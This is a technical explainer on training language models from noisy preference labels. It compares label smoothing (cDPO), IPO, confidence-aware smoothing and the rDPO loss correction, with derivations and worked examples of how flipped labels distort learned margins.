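# Robust training on noisy preference labels, and how it differs from confidence-based relabelling

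## Preference labels and the ways they go wrong

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, collect two responses to the same prompt, and ask a person or another AI system which is better. They then train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of these judgements, called preference labels, so that it produces more of the kind of response that was preferred. Some of the labels are wrong, and developers have two broad ways to handle them. Robust training uses only the labelled data and changes the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or the weight of each pair, so that wrong labels do less harm. Confidence-based relabelling uses a second model, called a judge, to assess each pair, then swaps, removes, softens or reweights the pair based on the judge's confidence.

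### How a model learns from pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which one was preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The label doesn't record whether the choice was obvious or very close.

To get from verdicts to strengths of preference, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of one response winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

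P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 2.2 gives 90%, and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. These leads are log-odds. A 90% chance means odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Under this model the weaker response sometimes wins even when nobody makes a mistake, which makes errors harder to count.

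*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the older way of using the pairs, which has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number for a response. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher and rises steadily as the rejected response scores further above the chosen one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses with high scores, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model.

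Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, set out the derivation. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) for the probability under the frozen starting model, and β for the price of drift. The model that best trades reward against drift makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term drops out of the difference, and what remains is the margin:

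m = β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

The DPO loss is −log σ(m). In effect, DPO fits a Bradley-Terry model in which the language model's own probabilities supply the scores, and σ(m) is the implied probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), so the pairs that the model currently ranks against their labels get the most weight. This is useful when the model is wrong, but Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that it amplifies the error when the label is wrong.

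### Kinds of bad label

The simplest kind of bad label is a slip, where the labeller misreads the prompt, loses attention or hits the wrong button. A slip has a right answer, and the same labeller would usually give it on a second look. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *RE-PO* that standard training gives an accidental misclick the same weight as a careful judgement.

Many other labels are forced choices. Annotation schemes for text usually don't allow ties, according to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), so a labeller who sees no difference still has to pick one response. Wang and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant dialogues that Anthropic published in 2022. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or programme the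 user wants. The average reward gap between the two across ten reward models is 0.0027, which gives the higher-scoring response a 50.07% chance of winning. Pairs like this are common in HH-RLHF, according to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which also argues that a plain Bradley-Terry fit misjudges the strength of preferences if the labellers would have declared ties.

People also disagree about some pairs for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 contested examples from each of two datasets. Labellers disagreed about response length, formatting, matters of taste in open-ended requests, and whether and how to refuse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides a true label. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal, and recommends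 that dataset builders record it. A single label on such a pair is one draw from a divided population, so calling it an error assumes that the majority is right.

Systematic bias is harder to spot because the labels look consistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a labeller who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. The best-known bias is towards longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its list, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. The same paper found that when the two responses changed places, Claude-v1 gave a consistent verdict in only 23.8% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.0%. This second test used very similar answers.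 All these models are from 2023, so the sizes of the effects have surely changed, but this is still the kind of error to worry about when an AI system supplies the labels. Bias can also be hard to separate from taste. *Diverging Preferences* accepts that human labels favour long responses in aggregate, but finds that individuals often disagree about how much length they want.

Finally, a pair can have an unusable prompt or two poor responses. Even a correct label may then teach the model little beyond which failure is milder. Gao and colleagues describe a robotics benchmark with a simulated labeller that skips such pairs, but they leave that behaviour out of their own experiments as unrealistic for language data. Other pairs are too hard for the labeller to judge, so the label is more or less a guess. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports prompts for which only a domain expert could easily say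 which response was better.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses corrects a label that the annotator chose by mistake. It doesn't help when the responses are tied or both poor, and on a question of taste it replaces one person's preference with another's.

### How errors spread over a dataset

Researchers need a rule for which labels go wrong, in both theory and experiments. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance η of being wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues build their theory on this assumption. Experimenters like it too, because a random number generator can produce it. In its tests, *PLC-DPO* (2026) reverses the responses in each training pair independently, with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 30%. These flips come on top of any errors already in the dataset, so a "0% noise" condition in these experiments means no added noise. If 20% of the original labels were wrong,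 a further 20% of random flips would bring the total to 32%, since some flips would correct existing errors.

Under instance-dependent noise, the chance that a label is flipped varies with the pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that preference data normally has this kind of noise, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. To simulate it, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses a reward model to score both responses in each HH-RLHF pair, gives pairs with closer scores a higher chance of a flip, and rescales the rates to an average of 20% or 40%. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, instead divide noise by cause, analysing mislabelling and uncertainty as separate noise models.

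Systematic noise follows a feature of the responses, such as length or tone, so it biases labels in the same direction across many pairs. It is formally a case of instance-dependent noise, but it is much more harmful than random errors, which dilute the signal but average out as data accumulates. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes in its taxonomy of annotator disagreement that systematic variation is structure a model can learn. When that variation comes from labelling errors, the model can learn the errors. For example, a strong length bias can push the flip rate above one half on pairs where the longer response is worse, even though the dataset as a whole looks fairly clean.

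### What the measurements measure

Nobody has an error-free copy of the public datasets, so every published noise level measures how much the labels disagree with some other imperfect reference. The estimate varies greatly depending on which reference is used.

The most direct comparison is between labellers. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's training labellers. The rate of disagreement differs from each labeller's error rate. If two labellers each err independently on a share e of pairs, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Under that simple model, 63% agreement implies that each labeller errs on about 25% of pairs, and 72.6% agreement implies about 16%.

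Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. For about 25% of the training pairs the average was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label. As a check, they had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It matched the original label in 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. The pairs with the lowest gaps therefore do seem to have mostly reversed labels. The 25% is a rougher estimate of how many labels are reversed, since it includes pairs barely below zero, and ten models trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes.

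*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check labels in the HH-RLHF test split. Gemini judged 18.4% of randomly picked labels wrong, compared with 31.5% of those that the paper's own method had flagged. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the same pairs, all three models agreed on only 48% of them. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong, so the 18.4% reflects Gemini's threshold as much as the data.

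Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding probable label errors, on five datasets. They treated each response as a separate item with its own label, which probably inflates the estimated error rates for HH-RLHF and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), because a good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled on its own. For UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 scores, they estimate an error rate of only about 6%. Yet *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of 59–68% for the same dataset and finds that an independent reward model matches about 75% of its preference orderings.

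| Dataset | Comparison | Share in doubt | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers against Anthropic researchers | about 37% | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, training split | Average of ten reward models | about 25% | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, test split | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random cases | 18.4% | *First-Order In-Context Shapley* |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab, single responses | 39.0% | Pan and colleagues |
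| UltraFeedback | Human agreement | 32–41% | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| UltraFeedback | Independent reward model | about 25% | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| UltraFeedback | Cleanlab, single responses | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP | Cleanlab, single responses | 47.8% | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab, single responses | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Cleanlab, single responses | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |

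### Where "20–40%" comes from

Papers on robust preference tuning tend to open by saying that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. Cao and colleagues write that this share of pairs in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent", and cite Gao and colleagues. Liang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues plus six other papers, but Gao and colleagues compiled their table of noise rates from those same six, so both papers' support for the figure traces back to that table.

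Most of the table's rows concern labels from AI judges and reward models. Only one covers human labels, giving 19–37% for MT-bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chat models, and citing Zheng and colleagues. Gao and colleagues attribute these labels to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they call expert-level. Two of these labellers agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a third possible verdict (random voting would give 33%). The 19–37% range therefore matches their rates of disagreement.

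The human part of the range is the rate at which two experts disagreed on an evaluation set, and its upper end includes cases where only one of them called a tie. The MT-bench row for AI judges, 15–34%, is likewise 100 minus GPT-4's agreement with humans. By the formula above, 19% disagreement would correspond to an error rate of about 11% per labeller. These figures don't show that real training sets have error rates below 20%, and the HH-RLHF figures suggest that one of them may not. But no source in the chain measured whether 20–40% of labels are corrupted.

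Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy when it contradicts the ranking of a trusted "gold" reward model. One of their simulated labellers prefers the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores. At γ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. In their settings, this labeller's noise rate is between 20% and 25% on a summarisation task and just under 30% on dialogue. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so if the gold scores are on the right scale, it already allows for this much noise even when labellers make no mistakes.

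### A running example

Suppose that labellers who make no slips prefer one response to another 90% of the time, and that 20% of recorded labels are flips, spread uniformly. The record favours the better response when a verdict for it survives (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or when a flip reverses a verdict against it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). Together that makes 0.74. Ordinary DPO minimises −0.74 log σ(m) − 0.26 log(1 − σ(m)), taking m as the margin in favour of the better response, and the minimum lies exactly at σ(m) = 0.74. Liang and colleagues prove the general version: for a true preference p, DPO fits p + (1 − 2p)η. (By the gold-ranking definition this pair would have 26% noise, since the 10% of honest minority verdicts count too.)

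The fitted margin still favours the right response, as it would at any uniform flip rate below one half, but it is 1.05 instead of 2.20. Stronger preferences are distorted more, because with a 20% flip rate no recorded preference can exceed 80%, however one-sided the true one is. A 99% preference is recorded as 79.4%, and its margin falls from 4.6 to 1.35.

Shrinking the margin doesn't change which of the two responses is ranked better, but it affects tuning, because the margin sets how far the model moves. With β = 0.5, the value in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the correct margin would raise the odds of the better response over the worse one 81-fold relative to the starting model, while the fitted margin raises them about 8-fold. Lowering β can make up the loss for one pair but not for all of them, because the margin for a 99% preference shrinks by a larger factor than the margin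 for a 90% one. A reward model has the same problem whenever its scores must balance a near-universal preference, such as not handing out a stranger's home address, against a mild one about style.

The 0.74 figure also holds only as an average over many comparable pairs. Most real pairs appear once, with one label, and a large model can fit them one by one. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so enough passes over a flipped pair will push the model towards the worse response. If the noise is not uniform, the majority of recorded labels can also favour the worse response. Where the flip rate is 60%, the same 90% preference is recorded as 42%.

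A recorded preference of 74% could come from a true preference of 90% with a fifth of the labels flipped, 80% with a tenth flipped, or 74% with none flipped. The recorded frequency alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Robust training resolves the ambiguity by making an assumption about the flip rate or about how wrong labels behave during training, and it changes how training uses each label. Relabelling instead gets a second opinion on each pair and inherits any errors in that opinion.

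## Label smoothing and conservative DPO

In ordinary training on a preference pair, the target probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is 1. Label smoothing lowers this target to 1 − ε, so ε = 0.1 gives a target of 0.9. It is one of the simplest forms of robust training, because it adds only one parameter to the loss and needs no information about which labels are wrong.

### From image labels to preference pairs

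Label smoothing comes from image classification, where *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed it as a regulariser, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A normal label gives probability 1 to the recorded category and 0 to all the others. Label smoothing replaces it with a weighted average of the normal label, with weight 1 − ε, and a uniform distribution over all categories, with weight ε. The paper shows that this adds a penalty for predictions that stray from the uniform distribution, with a weight of ε/(1 − ε) relative to the ordinary loss.

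A preference pair has only two possible labels, so a uniform random draw returns the recorded winner half the time. Under the original definition of label smoothing, an ε of 0.2 therefore lowers the target only to 0.9. Papers on preference tuning usually define ε as the full weight on the opposite label instead.

Chowdhury and colleagues credit the preference version to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, and call it conservative DPO, or cDPO. Its loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss on the recorded label and the DPO loss on the opposite label:

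L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Because log σ(−m) equals log σ(m) − m, the same loss can be written as −log σ(m) + εm. cDPO is therefore plain DPO plus a penalty of ε for every unit of margin in favour of the chosen response. The loss can also train a reward model, as Wang and colleagues did, with the gap between the two responses' scores in place of m.

### Where the push stops

The second form makes the gradient easy to find. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the charge adds ε, so cDPO weights each pair's gradient by

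σ(−m) − ε

While this weight is positive, training widens the margin. The weight reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, or m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Past that point the weight is negative and training pushes the margin back down. Plain DPO keeps widening the margin, because its weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

A finite margin can still allow a large change in the model, because the margin is β times the change in log-odds. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a margin of 2.20 lets the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The change per word is modest when spread over a few hundred words, but ε and β together determine how far training can go.

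Smoothing also doesn't target the labels most likely to be wrong. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the model gives the chosen response a 90% chance of winning in one pair and a 10% chance in another. Plain DPO weights the pairs 0.1 and 0.9, while cDPO weights them 0 and 0.8. If the model is reasonably accurate, the second label is more likely to be flipped, yet its share of the total weight rises from 90% under DPO to 100% under cDPO. Smoothing limits how far training can follow a wrong label, but it still gives more weight to a label that contradicts the model than to one that agrees with it.

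### IPO's fixed target

Mitchell's note also relates cDPO to identity preference optimization, or IPO, another variant of DPO with a finite target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains that IPO's designers wanted to avoid the over-optimisation that the Bradley-Terry assumption causes in DPO. Write d = m/β for the change in log-odds before the multiplication by β. The IPO loss on a pair is

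(d − 1/(2β))²

so training stops at d = 1/(2β) even when the label is a plain winner. On the margin scale the target is always m = 0.5, or an implied probability of 62%. cDPO would need an ε of about 0.38 to stop at the same place.

The gradient weight in cDPO cannot exceed 1 − ε, whereas the gradient of IPO's squared loss grows in proportion to the distance from the target. A flipped label that strongly conflicts with the model's current preference can therefore have more influence on training under IPO.

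IPO's targets are easier to correct than DPO's when the noise is uniform and the model averages over many comparable pairs. For a recorded preference of q, the best-fitting value of d is (2q − 1)/(2β), and a flip rate of η multiplies 2q − 1 by 1 − 2η for every pair. With 20% flips, the targets for 90% and 99% preferences both shrink to 60% of their noise-free values. Lowering β by 40% would restore both, whereas no single change of β does that for DPO. This correction still requires knowing the flip rate.

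### Smoothing on top of noise

It is tempting to read ε as an estimate of the flip rate: if a fifth of the labels are wrong, train towards 80%. The running example shows the problem. Plain DPO fits the recorded 74%, when the true preference is 90%. With ε = 0.2, cDPO fits

0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644

which is further from 0.9. The margin falls to 0.59, little more than half of plain DPO's, and at β = 0.5 the odds of the better response rise only about 3-fold instead of 8-fold.

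Label flips pull the recorded preference rates toward 50%, and smoothing pulls them further. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, make the general point that smoothing is equivalent to injecting symmetric noise into the labels. A 20% flip rate followed by smoothing with ε = 0.2 has the same average effect as a 32% flip rate. For any ε below one half, smoothing preserves the ranking in the recorded labels, whether that ranking is right or wrong.

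Chowdhury and colleagues show how cDPO can be derived from a model of label noise. If a share ε of labels are flipped, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. Minimising it in the running example would recover 0.9, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. cDPO instead averages −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m) with weights 1 − ε and ε, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss. This bound is easy to compute, but its minimum is at a different m, so minimising it does not recover 0.9.

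### Why smoothing can still help

Work on image and tabular data found that label smoothing often helps when labels are noisy. Lukasik and colleagues report that it can be competitive with methods that explicitly correct the loss for noise. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) calls its advantages over loss correction promising, but notes that little theory explains them beyond the idea of being conservative.

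Regularisation explains most of the apparent conflict. The 0.644 applies to a model that averages over many comparable pairs, but a large model can also memorise individual pairs, which changes the relevant target. If a pair's single recorded label is all that is known about it, the chosen response in the running example is the better one with probability 0.74. Its true preference is 0.9 if it is the better response and 0.1 if it is not, which averages to 0.692. A model that memorises the label moves towards 1 under plain DPO, but only to 0.8 under cDPO with ε = 0.2.

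| Setting | Memorised single label | Average over comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | heads towards 1 | 0.74 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.692 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.644 |
| Best value | 0.692 | 0.9 |

Smoothing improves the fit in the first column and worsens it in the second. Real training falls somewhere between the two, and gets closer to the first column with more passes over the data, a larger model or a smaller dataset. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) attributes a similar explanation to Lukasik and colleagues, who found that smoothing shrinks a model's weights as well as correcting some labels. Because the target is finite, training doesn't keep increasing the weights just to fit a few difficult examples.

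Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Let ε₀ be the amount of smoothing that would give the best test results if the labels were clean, which measures how much regularisation the problem needs. With two categories and a uniform flip rate η, the amount that reproduces the same model from noisy labels is

ε = (ε₀ − η) / (1 − 2η)

If ε₀ is 0.1, the best smoothing setting is about 0.06 at a 5% flip rate, zero at 10% and −0.17 at 20%. Noise already smooths the labels somewhat, so a developer should add less smoothing as noise increases. In their experiments on small tabular datasets, zero or positive smoothing likewise worked best at low noise, and negative smoothing became more competitive as noise rose.

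A negative ε subtracts part of the loss on the opposite label, which makes the fit sharper. If clean data would need no smoothing, the formula gives ε = −1/3 for the running example, and 4/3 × 0.74 − 1/3 × 0.26 is exactly 0.9. Loss corrections for a known flip rate, including the robust DPO (rDPO) of Chowdhury and colleagues, use the same subtraction. But the formula applies to the expected loss. Wei and colleagues warn that on a finite dataset, negative smoothing can also make a model more confident in its wrong predictions. They got better results by training with the ordinary loss first and switching to negative smoothing later.

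### From a good fit to good text

After preference tuning, a language model with well-fitted preference probabilities may still not generate the best responses. Image classification doesn't have this complication, because a classifier only needs to make correct predictions.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tested this with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. Its version of cDPO used a separate soft label for each pair, produced by the larger PaLM 2-L, instead of one constant ε. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, cDPO was the best on average at predicting which response in a pair would win. Plain DPO's accuracy was 94.0% on pairs like its training data but 61.6% on pairs that included a response from GPT-4. But DPO was better at writing plans. Its plans beat GPT-4's in 66.2% of comparisons, while cDPO's did so in only 35.7%. The gap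 was much smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where DPO beat PaLM 2-L's responses 86.2% of the time and cDPO 83.3%.

The paper's explanation starts with the models' use of greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step. If the starting model favours mediocre responses, a small, accurate margin may not be enough to shift it away from them, while DPO's exaggerated margin may be. The same thing happened in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where cDPO learned a policy that peaked in a low-reward region, while DPO's policy moved to a high-reward one.

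This is decent evidence that conservative margins have a downside, though its size is less certain because PaLM 2-L both supplied the training labels and judged the results, and because a lower β might have let cDPO's smaller margins move the model further. The distinction between fitting and generating may also affect where smoothing should go in the pipeline. In one test by Chowdhury and colleagues with 40% added label flips, smoothing hurt DPO but helped when applied to a separate reward model.

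### Choosing ε

The obvious rule, setting ε equal to an estimated flip rate, is hard to defend in general. It makes some sense for memorised labels, but for a model that averages over pairs, the formula from Wei and colleagues implies adjusting ε in the opposite direction. Estimates of the flip rate are also unreliable. The 20–40% range that Liang and colleagues repeat would put ε between 0.2 and 0.4, and the margin would stop growing at a value between 1.39 and 0.41. Taking the top of that range at face value would make the model very conservative.

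Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory but tune it by cross-validation in practice, training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The value they select depends on how they measure performance. If the held-out labels contain the same flips and the measure is ordinary log loss, the best score in the running example goes to a model that predicts 74%, so tuning will not favour one that predicts 90%. Cross-validation of this kind can find a useful amount of regularisation without revealing how many labels are wrong. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) instead derives an optimal smoothing level from a bound on generalisation error. Its experiments cover several kinds of label noise, but it does not establish whether smoothing helps when the labels are clean.

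Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) argue in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* that ε should depend on how one-sided the preference is, and call their method Confidence Aware Label Smoothing (CALS). They first look for the ε that brings the gradient from one sampled label closest to the gradient from the true preference q. Setting ε = 0 makes the gradient correct on average, but it varies with the sampled label. Raising ε to 0.5 removes this variation because the gradient no longer depends on which response won. The best compromise under squared error is ε = 2q(1 − q), which gives 0.18 for a 90% preference and 0.5 for an even one.

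Nobody knows q for a pair that appears once, so CALS groups pairs by the model's own forecasts:

1. During training, it sorts pairs into bins by how far the model's predicted probability is from 50%. Forecasts of 70% and 30% share a bin, since they differ only in which response comes first.
2. In each bin, it counts how often the recorded label contradicts the response that the model favours.
3. That share becomes the ε for the pairs in the bin, and the count continues as training goes on.

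Each bin starts from a preset ε, and a second setting controls how quickly new counts override it. The extra computation is negligible because training already produces the forecasts.

CALS is conservative by design. Huang and colleagues prove that for a preference q above one half, the fit settles at 1 − 2q + 2q², so a 90% preference with no flips becomes 82%. With flips, q is the recorded preference, so the running example's 74% becomes 61.5%, lower than cDPO's 64.4%. Labels that contradict the model raise ε whether the cause is a flip, an honest minority verdict or the model's own mistake.

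In tests on two language models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, responses from CALS won more comparisons than responses from DPO with a constant ε, as judged by both GPT-4 and a separate reward model. CALS also won at each of three starting values, which had little effect on its performance. The language-model experiments didn't add flipped labels to the data, so they show that an adaptive ε can beat a constant one on ordinary preference data but provide much less evidence about recovery from wrong labels. Huang and colleagues caution that their gradient analysis considers single examples and is hard to extend to large batches.

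### The setting in training libraries

Developers rarely need to write the code for these methods themselves. The reference code for DPO includes conservative DPO (cDPO) and IPO, according to SourcePulse's *direct-preference-optimization*, a summary of the project. In TRL, a popular open-source library for preference tuning, setting label_smoothing above zero turns the standard DPO loss into cDPO. TRL offers IPO as a separate loss type. *DPO Trainer*, a guide to TRL, also lists a loss called exo_pair, which requires label_smoothing to be above zero. This loss uses reverse KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the target gives either response a probability of zero.

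Smoothing values aren't always directly comparable between papers. A smoothing rate of 0.2 in Wei and colleagues' paper corresponds to ε = 0.1 in cDPO. Huang and colleagues list experimental settings of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which only make sense as values of 1 − ε because their theory keeps the smoothing parameter below one half.

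## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss for it, which is better than treating every label with caution. Uniform flips pull recorded preferences towards 50% by a predictable amount, so the loss can account for that and target the underlying preference. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived the correction for two-class classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), and Chowdhury and colleagues adapted it to preference pairs as robust DPO, or rDPO. They also cite Patrini and colleagues (2017), who dealt with more than two categories.

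Two corrections use the known flip rate. The noisy likelihood adjusts the model's predicted label probabilities for flips, then fits the adjusted probabilities to the recorded labels. The unbiased loss changes the penalty on each recorded label so that its average over possible flips equals the penalty for the clean label.

### The noisy likelihood

The noisy likelihood is the exact loss that cDPO approximates. It is minus the logarithm of the probability of the label on record,

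(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)

and in the running example it recovers the true 90% when ε = 0.2.

Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss biased because its average value over flips differs from the clean DPO loss, but its minimum is still in the right place when ε is correct. The term is easy to misread, and a 2026 paper calls the same loss "unbiased".

### Deriving rDPO

Natarajan and colleagues find the unbiased loss by writing down the conditions it must meet and solving for it. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the plain DPO loss and ℓ*(m) for the corrected one. For this derivation, m is the margin in favour of the response that the clean label marks as chosen. The record agrees with the clean label with probability 1 − ε, which costs ℓ*(m), and contradicts it with probability ε, which costs ℓ*(−m). The average must equal the clean loss whichever response the clean label favours:

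(1 − ε)ℓ*(m) + εℓ*(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε)ℓ*(−m) + εℓ*(m) = ℓ(−m)

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is the rDPO loss:

ℓ*(m) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

To check it, put the solution back into the first equation and leave out the division for a moment:

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m)

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m). In the running example, 74% of the recorded labels favour the better response, so the average rDPO loss puts a weight of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9 on ℓ(m) and 0.1 on ℓ(−m). Clean labels would give the same weights, so the fitted margin returns to 2.20.

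Natarajan and colleagues allow a different flip rate for each of the two label values. A preference pair usually needs only one rate, since the order of the responses is arbitrary. Two rates could suit a judge that tends to pick the response it reads first.

rDPO subtracts the loss on the opposite label, while cDPO adds it. It is easy to lose the minus sign. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, print (1 − ε) times the DPO loss plus ε times the loss on the opposite label, and call it rDPO. That is cDPO's formula, and in the running example it fits 64.4% instead of 90%. Their results include a row for rDPO, so anyone who wants to use that row should find out which loss they trained with. It is worth checking the formula in any paper that reports results for rDPO.

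### Why rDPO pushes harder on every pair

Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the rDPO loss on a recorded label simplifies to

−log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

where m is again the margin in favour of the recorded winner. cDPO charges ε for each unit of margin, and rDPO pays a bonus instead. At ε = 0.2 the bonus is one third per unit. The gradient weight is therefore

σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

which is larger than plain DPO's weight on every pair, including the flipped ones. This looks like the opposite of what a robust loss should do. If a label is wrong, rDPO moves the model in the wrong direction faster than DPO does.

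Chowdhury and colleagues answer that flips are the minority, so the extra pushes help on balance. In the running example, they help by exactly the right amount. Out of 100 recorded labels, 74 favour the better response and 26 favour the worse one. Each gets an extra push of one third, so the net extra push towards the better response is (74 − 26)/3 = 16 per 100 labels, which matches the gap between the recorded 74% and the true 90%.

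The noisy likelihood reaches the same answer with much gentler pushes. Its gradient weight is

(1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)]

The table compares the weights at ε = 0.2. Each column gives the probability that the model assigns to the recorded winner.

| Loss | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
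| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Suppose the model gives the better response a probability of 90%. Under rDPO, each of the 74 labels in its favour pushes the margin up with strength 0.43, and each of the 26 against it pushes the margin down with strength 1.23. The total is about 32 in each direction, so the margin doesn't change. Under the noisy likelihood, the total is about 5.4 in each direction. At any given margin, the ratio between the push from a label and the push from its opposite is the same under both losses, and only the size of the pushes differs.

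When the model gives the recorded winner a probability of only 1%, the noisy likelihood gives the label almost no weight, while rDPO gives it the largest weight in the table. The noisy likelihood therefore keeps the model from learning a flipped label when the model is right, but corrects the model very slowly when it is confidently wrong.

### No floor under a single pair

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that a corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss is always positive. The rDPO loss on a single pair also has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2, it becomes negative when the margin reaches about 1, and at large margins it falls by about a third for each additional unit of margin.

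Averaging over comparable pairs hides this, because pairs with the opposite label push the margin back. A model that memorises individual pairs has no such opposing push. Plain DPO also widens a memorised pair's margin indefinitely, but its push fades as the margin grows, while rDPO's never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), whether the label is right or wrong. So rDPO ties with the noisy likelihood as the best of these losses for a model that averages perfectly, but it is probably the worst for one that memorises.

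The proofs avoid the issue because Natarajan and colleagues assume a bounded loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues limit the size of the model's parameters and outputs. Even under these assumptions, the loss becomes noisier as margins grow. For a given clean label, the standard deviation of the loss over possible flips is about 0.67 times the size of the margin at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 times at ε = 0.4.

The missing floor comes from the logarithmic loss, so changing the loss removes it. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction applies to IPO, which trains towards a fixed change in log-odds, d = 1/(2β). Putting IPO's squared loss through the formula gives, up to a constant,

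(d − 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)))²

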